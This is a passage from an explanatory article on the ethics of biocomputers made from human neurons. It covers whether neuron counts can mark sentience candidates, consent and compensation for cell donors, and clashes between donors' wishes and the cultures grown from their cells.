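Even an accurate neuron count would miss the features that matter most on the structure view. A rule based on neuron counts would cover a large sheet of cortical cells but exempt a much smaller organoid with a working brainstem, although Birch would worry more about the organoid. The rule would also give companies a reason to get more out of fewer neurons, as Cortical Labs is already trying to do. If connections matter more than numbers, this could encourage the designs that deserve closer scrutiny.

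Nobody can currently justify a particular neuron limit. A limit of 100,000 neurons would cover every CL1, while a limit at the level of a mouse would cover none. Neuron counts could still be useful in the records that the Nuffield Council wants institutions to keep. Its report lists other factors that might make a system a sentience candidate, including its biological complexity, any connection to a computer that lets it interact with its surroundings, and the purpose of the research. A high count could be a reason to check these factors, but it would not settle whether the system is a candidate.

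### What cell donors should know

The people whose cells go into a biological computer have claims of their own, whether or not the device can feel anything. In July 2026, researchers argued in *Nature* that current consent procedures do not make clear that donated cells could end up in computers, including commercial ones. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that most of the cells in this research come from volunteers who gave tissue for medical or biological studies. Many of these volunteers probably expected to help develop treatments.

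Tissue banks often rely on broad consent, which lets researchers use samples in studies that nobody has planned yet. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) cites an example from the *Nature* article of how this can go wrong. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood for diabetes research. They later discovered that scientists had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

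The researchers would prefer to create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If that is impossible, scientists should ask earlier donors for fresh consent. If neither is feasible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether scientists may use the existing cells. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Henry Greely also says that broad consent is not enough for controversial research.

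Tissue banks could seek more detailed consent by letting donors choose between types of research, or by contacting them about each new use. The Nuffield Council's report notes that this takes money and staff, and that some donors would rather not hear from the bank again. It recommends reviewing what donors are told, and says British tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad if the planned use would not meet British legal or ethical standards.

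Donors may also want a share of the profits. Savulescu and colleagues recall Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman whose cancer cells were used to develop valuable medical products without her knowledge or consent. In the same article, Kagan says donors should give fully informed consent and have the chance to agree on compensation.

Using a computer made of human neurons could violate a donor's wishes even if the computer felt nothing. Some people in an American study saw organoids as an extension of the donor, which helps to explain why donors may care what happens to the organoids. But a donor does not feel what happens to the culture, and if the culture could suffer, the donor's consent would not make the suffering acceptable. A computer made of mouse neurons could raise the same worry about suffering, although it would have no human donor.

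A donor's claims could conflict with those of the cultures grown from their cells. The donor might withdraw consent and ask a company to destroy every culture. If the cultures feel nothing, the company has no reason to refuse on their behalf. If they are sentient but have only welfare protection, the company could destroy them painlessly. If they had a right to life, the donor's change of mind would not be enough to justify destroying them.
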